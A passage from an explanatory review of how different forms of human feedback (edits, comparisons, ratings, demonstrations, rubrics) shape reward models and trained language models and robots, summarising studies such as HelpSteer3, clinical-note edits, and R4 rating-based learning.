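| As a cost | Favours drafts that need fewer changes | A large edit is not always an important one |

Suppose someone deletes the false sentence from the page-long ibuprofen answer but leaves the headings and padding. Training the model to imitate the edited version teaches it to write padding. Treating the edit as a preference assumes only that the new version is better than the old one, which is true. Using the size of the edit to measure how bad the original was could be misleading, because changing "does not interact" to "interacts" takes a few characters, whereas turning a list into paragraphs may take hundreds.

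Treating edits as preferences needs an assumption about how people edit. Misra and colleagues assume that

P(draft → new version) / P(new version → draft) = p(new version) / p(draft)

The left side compares how likely the user is to make the edit with how likely they are to make the reverse edit. On the right, p is the probability that an ideal model for this user would write each version. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write the new version as the draft, users are four times as likely to turn the draft into the new version as to do the reverse. If the original model also writes both versions equally often, the new version is preferred in 80% of the edits between them, and the data follow the Bradley-Terry model.

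The assumption can hold even when users are lazy, because someone who makes half as many edits in both directions leaves the ratio unchanged. But it can fail when edits are easier in one direction, as many are. Deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes minutes, so people may cut a mediocre paragraph more readily than they would add a useful one. A model trained on such edits could learn to write answers that are too short.

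Editors may also be anchored by the draft, so that their final text is closer to it than what they would have written from scratch. This is hard to measure. For the emails in Shaikh and colleagues' study, participants changed nearly half of the draft, but we don't know how much of the other half they would have written themselves. Researchers could find out by giving a random half of the writers a draft and the rest a blank page.

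Misra and colleagues proved that the strengths of the three uses depend on the users and the data, so they trained a separate model for each, plus one that combined the first two. During deployment, an algorithm tried all four and gradually shifted towards the one whose drafts needed the least editing. In two writing tasks, this worked better than relying on any single use. But the users were simulated, so the experiment does not show whether real people's edits satisfy the assumption.

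### Paying people to edit

A company that wants edits on particular topics has to pay for them, and paid editors have different incentives from people fixing their own emails. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected data for NVIDIA in two stages. First, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness in words and explained their judgment in 2 to 10 sentences. As in *HelpSteer2*, the team kept the three judgments that agreed most. A separate group then used the explanations to edit the answer. The editors did not receive answers that most annotators found perfectly helpful, which needed no changes, or not helpful at all, which needed rewriting.

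The final data contain 14,461 edited answers, and feedback on 81,642. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part in the project.

At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. The researchers think this is because editors, unlike the feedback writers, have to fix any major problem they admit to.

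Changes in answer length support this explanation. The team had the faulty edits redone and kept 3,274 answers that had both a faulty and an acceptable edit, all from the general and science categories. Faulty edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while acceptable ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues note that deleting is easier than writing, and this difference in effort breaks the assumption that edits show preferences.

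Editors also had to summarise their changes. A language model checked each summary against the feedback, and the team left out any feedback that the summary did not address. This is a useful check on whether editors followed instructions, but it relies on their own account of the changes and does not show that the new version is better.

All these checks make corrections expensive. The paper gives no prices, but each usable edit took at least three people to write feedback and one to edit, before any reworking. Comparing two answers needs only one person, although careful teams collect several judgments for each comparison.

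Training on edits can also cause problems. A model trained to imitate the HelpSteer3 editors often returned the answer unchanged. The researchers suspect it learned this shortcut because human editors keep most of the words, so a copy gets most of the text right. To correct this, they trained the model to prefer good edits to unchanged copies.

### Correct edits that teach the wrong lesson

An expert's edit can be accurate and still be bad training data. Suppose a doctor adds to an AI-written note that the patient's blood pressure has risen since the last visit. If the doctor learned this from a conversation that the AI had no access to, a model trained on the edit learns to report changes in blood pressure without evidence.

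In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 AI-drafted notes that clinicians in more than 50 specialties had edited. They estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support.

They could not release those notes, so they tested the effect on training with partly artificial data. Three small language models summarised hospital stays from patients' records. GPT-5.5 then edited the summaries to match what the clinicians had written, and each model trained on the edited versions of its own drafts.

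| Model | Overlap with clinicians' summaries | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

*Scores before and after training on all edits. Overlap measures shared clinical terms, and accuracy measures whether the patient's records support the summary.*

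The models learned to include the kinds of details clinicians include, but they also invented more details. A team that tracked only the overlap would have concluded that training on the edits clearly succeeded.

Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to split each edit into separate changes and undo those that the records did not support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement in overlap with little or no loss of accuracy. In 8 of 10 cases, nurse practitioners found the untrained model's summaries better supported by the records than those of the model trained on all edits. Summaries from the model trained on the filtered edits were at least as well supported as the untrained model's in 9 of 10 cases.

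The researchers also tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's taste, such as a liking for bullet points, but this was harder. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on whether an edit was a matter of taste for only 52% of changes, and the three experts were unanimous on only 64%. GPT-5.5 matched clinicians' labels about 78% of the time in the Gemma data when judging whether the records supported a change.

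The artificial edits were meant to reproduce everything in a clinician's summary, but a busy clinician might fix only the worst errors, so the size of the effect could differ in practice. Some unsupported details may also come from records missing from the dataset. Checking edits is also slow, as the nurse practitioners needed about 18 minutes to judge a single change.

### When comparisons leave less ambiguity

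In theory, comparisons can reveal more about a person's preferences than demonstrations or corrections. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved this for an ideal teacher who knows the true reward and picks feedback to convey it. As in the robot studies, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback rules out the weights that contradict it, and the volume of the remaining weights measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

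Consider three answers scored on two features.

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 2 |
| Answer B | 2 | 0 |
| Answer C | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the person demonstrates A, which shows that A is at least as good as B and C. A beats B only if brevity has a positive weight, but the weight on accuracy could still be negative. With weights of −0.4 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, A, B and C score 1.2, −0.8 and 1.0, so A wins. A learner could conclude from the demonstration that the person slightly dislikes accuracy.

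If the person also compares B with C and prefers B, accuracy must have at least half the weight of brevity. If we draw the two weights as a direction on a plane, the demonstration alone leaves a 117-degree range of possible directions, and the extra comparison narrows it to 63 degrees. Comparisons can add this information because they can rank the other options, while a demonstration shows only which option is best.

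Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stopping the robot. But their proofs assume conditions that preference data rarely meet.

The version of the theory that discards any reward weights contradicting an answer requires the person to never make a mistake, because one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward. Annotators are least consistent on close pairs, which are the ones that would separate similar rewards.

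The teacher must also be free to compare any two outputs. The whole advantage of comparisons over corrections comes from this freedom. In the propositions, a correction compares two paths with the same starting point, while a comparison can involve paths with different starting points. For a chatbot, the starting point is the prompt, and annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Under that restriction, unlimited comparisons would leave the same ambiguity as unlimited corrections of this ideal kind. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem on the limits of comparing answers within a prompt depends on the same restriction.

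A simulation by Larian and colleagues shows how much the choice of pairs matters. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the program picked feedback at random, the robot learned less from comparisons than from being stopped. Two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, while people would stop the robot just before it reached the lava. When the program chose the most informative feedback, every form of feedback brought the robot close to the best possible performance.

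The remaining condition is unlimited feedback, and the order reverses without it. With only five pieces of feedback in a simple grid world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each one implies that the person's path is better than many alternatives. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where the learner chose which form to request: demonstrations were best at first, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for refining its estimate. But the grid-world test counted one demonstration the same as one comparison, and writing an answer usually takes a person much longer than choosing between two.

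## Which forms train the best models?

Reliable labels can still train a poor model. They also have to cover the situations the trained system will encounter and suit the loss, the formula that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data. Cost matters too, because a team can collect more labels if each one is cheaper.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on choices between video clips lasting one to two seconds. For one robot, people's choices gave better results than error-free choices computed from the task's true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently helped it learn.

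In the game Pong, error-free choices between clips sometimes trained a bad player. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, some players learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they volleyed endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

### Exact scores that trained worse robots

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. To find out whether comparisons were also easier to learn from, they replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward. The program either picked the better of two clips or reported a clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better across seven Atari games.

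The likely cause of the robots' results is the loss function. Human noise can't explain them, because the program made no errors. The scores didn't lack information either, since exact scores for 700 clips imply the order of 244,650 pairs. But the reward model trained on scores minimised squared error, and the robots' rewards varied widely in size. Suppose a model predicts 90 for a clip worth 100, and swaps the values of two clips worth 1 and 2. The first mistake adds 100 to the total squared error and the swap adds only 2, although only the swap puts clips in the wrong order. In the Atari games, the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoided this problem.

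### Six forms of simulated feedback

The broadest comparison is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which tested six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with moving robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. Programs generated all the feedback, using the true reward or the behaviour of expert programs.

| Form | What the program supplied | Loss |
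|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on a segment's total reward | Squared error |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher total reward, leaving out close pairs | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert's segment, treated as better than random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's segment, treated as better than the original from the same starting point | Bradley-Terry |
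| Description | The average reward of a group of similar situations and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | The group with the higher average reward | Bradley-Terry |

Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the two descriptive forms. The segments came from programs at many stages of training, so they included clumsy and skilled behaviour. The researchers made five datasets for each environment, trained a reward model on each form, and trained a new agent to maximise that model's scores.

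With perfect feedback, some forms produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In other environments, including the Swimmer and Ant robots, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best for Swimmer. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across the environments.

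Descriptions had a large advantage because they contain so much information. Ten thousand average rewards for specific situations nearly give the learner the scoring rule itself, whereas a rating reduces up to 50 steps to one of ten levels. But people would find descriptions hard to supply, as Metz and colleagues acknowledge. A person can say whether a robot walked well, but not how much reward a particular set of joint angles and motor commands deserves.

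The study does not cleanly separate the effects of format and loss, because ratings and comparisons came from the same total rewards but used different losses. Demonstrations and corrections are easier to interpret because they used the same expert segments and the same loss. Any difference between them came from the behaviour that training treated as worse.

When demonstrations were used as the preferred option, random behaviour worked better as the rejected option than other imperfect behaviour did, but this does not hold everywhere. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) trained a learner in a driving simulator on pairs of preferred and rejected actions, with a program standing in for the human driver. Replacing the rejected actions with random ones made training fail. Imitating only the preferred actions also worked poorly, so the same feedback produced a good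 or a bad driver depending on the loss.

Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the agent trained on it performed. For Ant, the learned scores correlated closely with the true reward, but the agents performed badly. For Humanoid, the correlation was weaker, yet the agents came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations. An agent needs scores that lead it towards better behaviour from whatever state it is in, and a correlation over a fixed set of segments does not measure this directly.

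### The same noise for every form

The researchers then added errors using a common scheme. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, the random error in a rating had a standard deviation of 2.5 points before they limited the results to the 10-point scale. For comparisons, they added noise to the total rewards and reversed the label if this changed the order, which mostly affected close pairs. For demonstrations, they added errors to the recorded positions and actions.

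Noise most reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on ratings and comparisons. Those trained on descriptions were more stable, and those trained on demonstrations, which were less accurate to begin with, also changed less. The agents often still performed well when the reward models had become much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents' performance, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from learning too much from tiny differences. Wu also found, in experiments with reversed labels, that a reward model can keep most of its ability to rank answers when many labels are wrong.

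This study assumes a noise level for each form and measures how useful the form is at that level, so it doesn't show how noisy people's feedback is. If people's ratings have a noise level of 0.5 and their comparisons 0.25, a team should compare the results at those levels, but it can't learn those levels from the simulation. The simulated errors also leave out biases that people share, such as a liking for long answers. The noise in demonstrations is especially artificial, because a program adds noise to an expert's recording, while a person who struggles with the controls makes different mistakes.

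When the researchers reduced the number of labels, performance fell less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions. That test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers set the rating bands and groups using the full dataset before taking a smaller sample.

Combining the forms had mixed results. The researchers put the six reward models' scores on a common scale, then took either a plain average or one that gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty. The combination matched the best single form for the HalfCheetah robot but did no better than the average single form for Walker2d. In preliminary tests on HalfCheetah, every pair of forms that excluded corrections, the weakest form there, outperformed either form alone. A team that combines forms should therefore check whether each one helps.

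### What happens when a learner trusts people too much

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, listed factors that could affect the quality of feedback, including its form, the task and the person's knowledge, and noted that few studies with people had examined them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proposed a way to measure one part of feedback quality, how consistently a person picks good options. This is β in the formula they used from Jeon and colleagues. Earlier systems often set β to 1 or another fixed value for every form of feedback.

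Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β separately for each form. They gave a person a known goal, asked for feedback that served it, and chose the β that made the person's answers most probable. In simulations on a small grid, 20 such answers were enough for the learner to perform about as well as one that knew the true β.

Overestimating β can lead a learner to the wrong conclusion. Suppose answer A is 4 units better than answer B, and annotators have a β of 0.35, so they choose A 80% of the time. Four of five annotators choose A. The learner starts with two explanations it considers equally likely, that A is 4 units better or that B is half a unit better.

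With the correct β, the votes favour the first explanation by 3.5 to 1. If the learner assumes a β of 2, the votes favour the second by 11 to 1. People with a β of 2 would be so consistent that they would almost never reject an answer 4 units better, so the single vote for B outweighs the four for A.

Underestimating β did much less harm in the simulations. It makes a learner more cautious, so the learner may need more feedback but is less likely to draw a confident conclusion from a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low value when no good estimate is available.

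β is a single number, so it cannot describe every kind of error. Fitting it helped when simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. If annotators favour long answers, for example, a low β reduces the weight of all their judgments but does not correct for length. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of this type are too simple and that researchers need more realistic ones.

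β also affects which form is most informative. In the simulations, the learner learned most from demonstrations when people were very consistent and most from comparisons when they were not, even when both forms had the same β. A careless demonstrator can choose among many options that reveal little about the goal, whereas a comparison can leave those options out. The order that worked best in Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations first and comparisons later, is therefore a poor rule for inconsistent demonstrators.

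Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was particularly helpful when the learner could choose which form to request. But the researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study does not show that people's demonstrations are generally noisier than their comparisons. The researchers also treated both forms as equally demanding to give.

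### Which forms are tiring to give

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured the effort of teaching with 144 online participants. Half of them taught a program to land a spacecraft, and the other half taught one to caption photographs. Each person used four forms:

- giving a demonstration, by flying the craft or typing a one-word caption
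- giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- choosing the better of two attempts
- marking the best part of a landing, or the part of a photograph that best justified a caption

While they worked, participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slower reactions meant the teaching was taking more of their attention. They also reported their mental effort, frustration and confidence.

Marking the best part was the most demanding and least usable form in both tasks. Demonstrations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were the least demanding, so both were easier ways to teach than comparisons. But the demonstrations were unusually simple, since typing one word takes much less work than writing a page of medical advice. A thumbs-up is also easier than choosing among seven points on a scale.

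Koppol and colleagues measured workload, time, confidence and usability, but not whether the answers were right, so their study does not show which form gave the most accurate data. They cite earlier research linking heavy mental workload to worse performance, which makes it plausible that tiring forms produce more errors. They did not test corrections, although they classify corrections in the same family as marking the best part.

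### Ratings and preferences for the same chatbot answers

For language models, the closest match is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in which Wang and colleagues trained reward models, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on ratings and graded comparisons of the same answers. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7, effectively a tie.

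The loss function made at least as much difference as the format, since the comparison-trained model performed comparably only when training gave strong preferences more weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the format nor the training method matters much if training uses all the information in the labels.

To isolate the effect of the format, they also converted the ratings into comparisons and trained on them with the same loss as the direct comparisons. When training started from the rating-trained model, the converted ratings gave a score of 92.9 and the direct comparisons 93.7. This gap is too small to be sure of, but it was larger when they skipped the reward model and trained the language model directly with DPO.

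| Test | How GPT-4 judges it | Before training | Converted ratings | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Comparison | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Comparison | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| MT-Bench | Score from 1 to 10 | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 |

Models trained on direct comparisons scored 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval than models trained on converted ratings, with a margin of error of about four points. Both used the same loss, so the difference came from the labels. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and converted ratings cannot record those preferences. The comparisons may also have benefited from being made after annotators had rated both answers in detail.

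On MT-Bench, where the judge gives scores, the lead almost disappeared. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that evaluation can favour models trained in the same format. However, MT-Bench has only 80 two-part questions and may be too small to detect the difference.

Removing unreliable labels affected the reward model about as much as changing the format did. The best version scored 93.7 before a final adjustment raised it to 94.1. Keeping the items on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every annotator's judgment, instead of only the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3.

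The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. Using the same prompts and the same reward model, the researchers trained one chatbot with PPO and another with REINFORCE. The PPO chatbot scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, and the REINFORCE chatbot scored 85.0. The REINFORCE chatbot wrote longer answers, but it also led by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. A team that compared two feedback formats while also changing the algorithm could easily mistake the algorithm's effect for a difference between formats.

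These results date from 2024, but Khorasani and colleagues' 2026 tests on the newer HelpSteer3 data also suggest that other training choices matter more than simple margins.

### Rubric scores as rewards

In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks each new answer against written criteria, and the points it awards become the reward. People's judgments shape the criteria, so nobody has to label every answer. But a gap in the rubric affects every answer the judge scores. If a rubric for answers about ibuprofen gives a point for mentioning blood pressure but none for clarity, training doesn't reward the model for explaining the risk clearly.

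*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers indirect evidence on whether it helps to split a judgment into parts. A reward model that learned ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for one that learned helpfulness alone. The researchers had chosen the weights of the five ratings to do well on RewardBench, which should have favoured the five-rating model. But the ratings covered general qualities, and a rubric for one question can list facts that a general rating might miss.

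More detailed feedback did not help in another test on the same data. A model trained to write out annotators' reasons before choosing an answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

Yang and colleagues' legal data suggest that training with a weak rubric could require far more data. The lawyers' single judgments beat chance by about 17 percentage points for comparisons but only 4 for rubric scores. If the mistakes were random, a model would need about 16 times as many rubric-based choices to get an equally clear signal. That ratio is very uncertain because the rubric scores were so close to chance.

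Teams can also collect feedback in one format and train on another. Lv and colleagues used experts' comparisons of research reports to learn how to write a rubric for each question. The experts only have to pick the better report, and the resulting rubrics can score new ones.

### A loss that uses only the order of ratings

Squared error treats the steps between ratings as equal. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that avoids this assumption by learning only from the order of the ratings. At each training step, R4 takes one robot attempt from each rating level, predicts each attempt's total reward and ranks the attempts by those predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

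Suppose three attempts have ratings of 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), and the reward model predicts totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. Their predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Training uses a smoothed version of the ranks because ordinary ranks change in whole-number steps, which give the model no gradual way to improve.

An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning, divides the range of predicted rewards into fixed bands and pushes each attempt's predicted reward towards the middle of the band for its rating. Two attempts that a person called "good" then get similar predicted rewards, even if one is much better, while R4 allows their rewards to differ. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, if the ratings contain no errors, R4 accepts exactly those reward functions that put the rating levels in the right order, whereas the older method can rule out the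 true reward function.

R4 led to faster learning or better final performance than the other method in all three simulated-rating robot tasks. Both methods used identical ratings, and only the loss differed in this comparison.

A further test measured R4 against the older method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned faster than all four in three of the six tasks and reached a higher final performance in four tasks. Each method had the same number of labels, although a comparison requires a person to watch two attempts and a rating only one. But R4 also had its own way of selecting attempts to label, and its rating levels could change during training. The labels came from a program that made no mistakes. The results therefore show that a complete system built on ratings can beat systems built on comparisons, but they don't show that people's ratings are better data.

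Eight people later gave 100 ratings each in one or both of two robot tasks, choosing their own number of rating levels (they used between 4 and 12). R4 again beat the older method, and it did only slightly worse with people's ratings than with simulated ones. Each reward model learned from only one person's ratings. If several people's ratings were pooled, differences in how they use the scale could distort the model.

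The participants often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about things the true reward leaves out, but it could also be noise. Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them made comparisons, so the study cannot show whether the same people would have trained better robots by comparing attempts.
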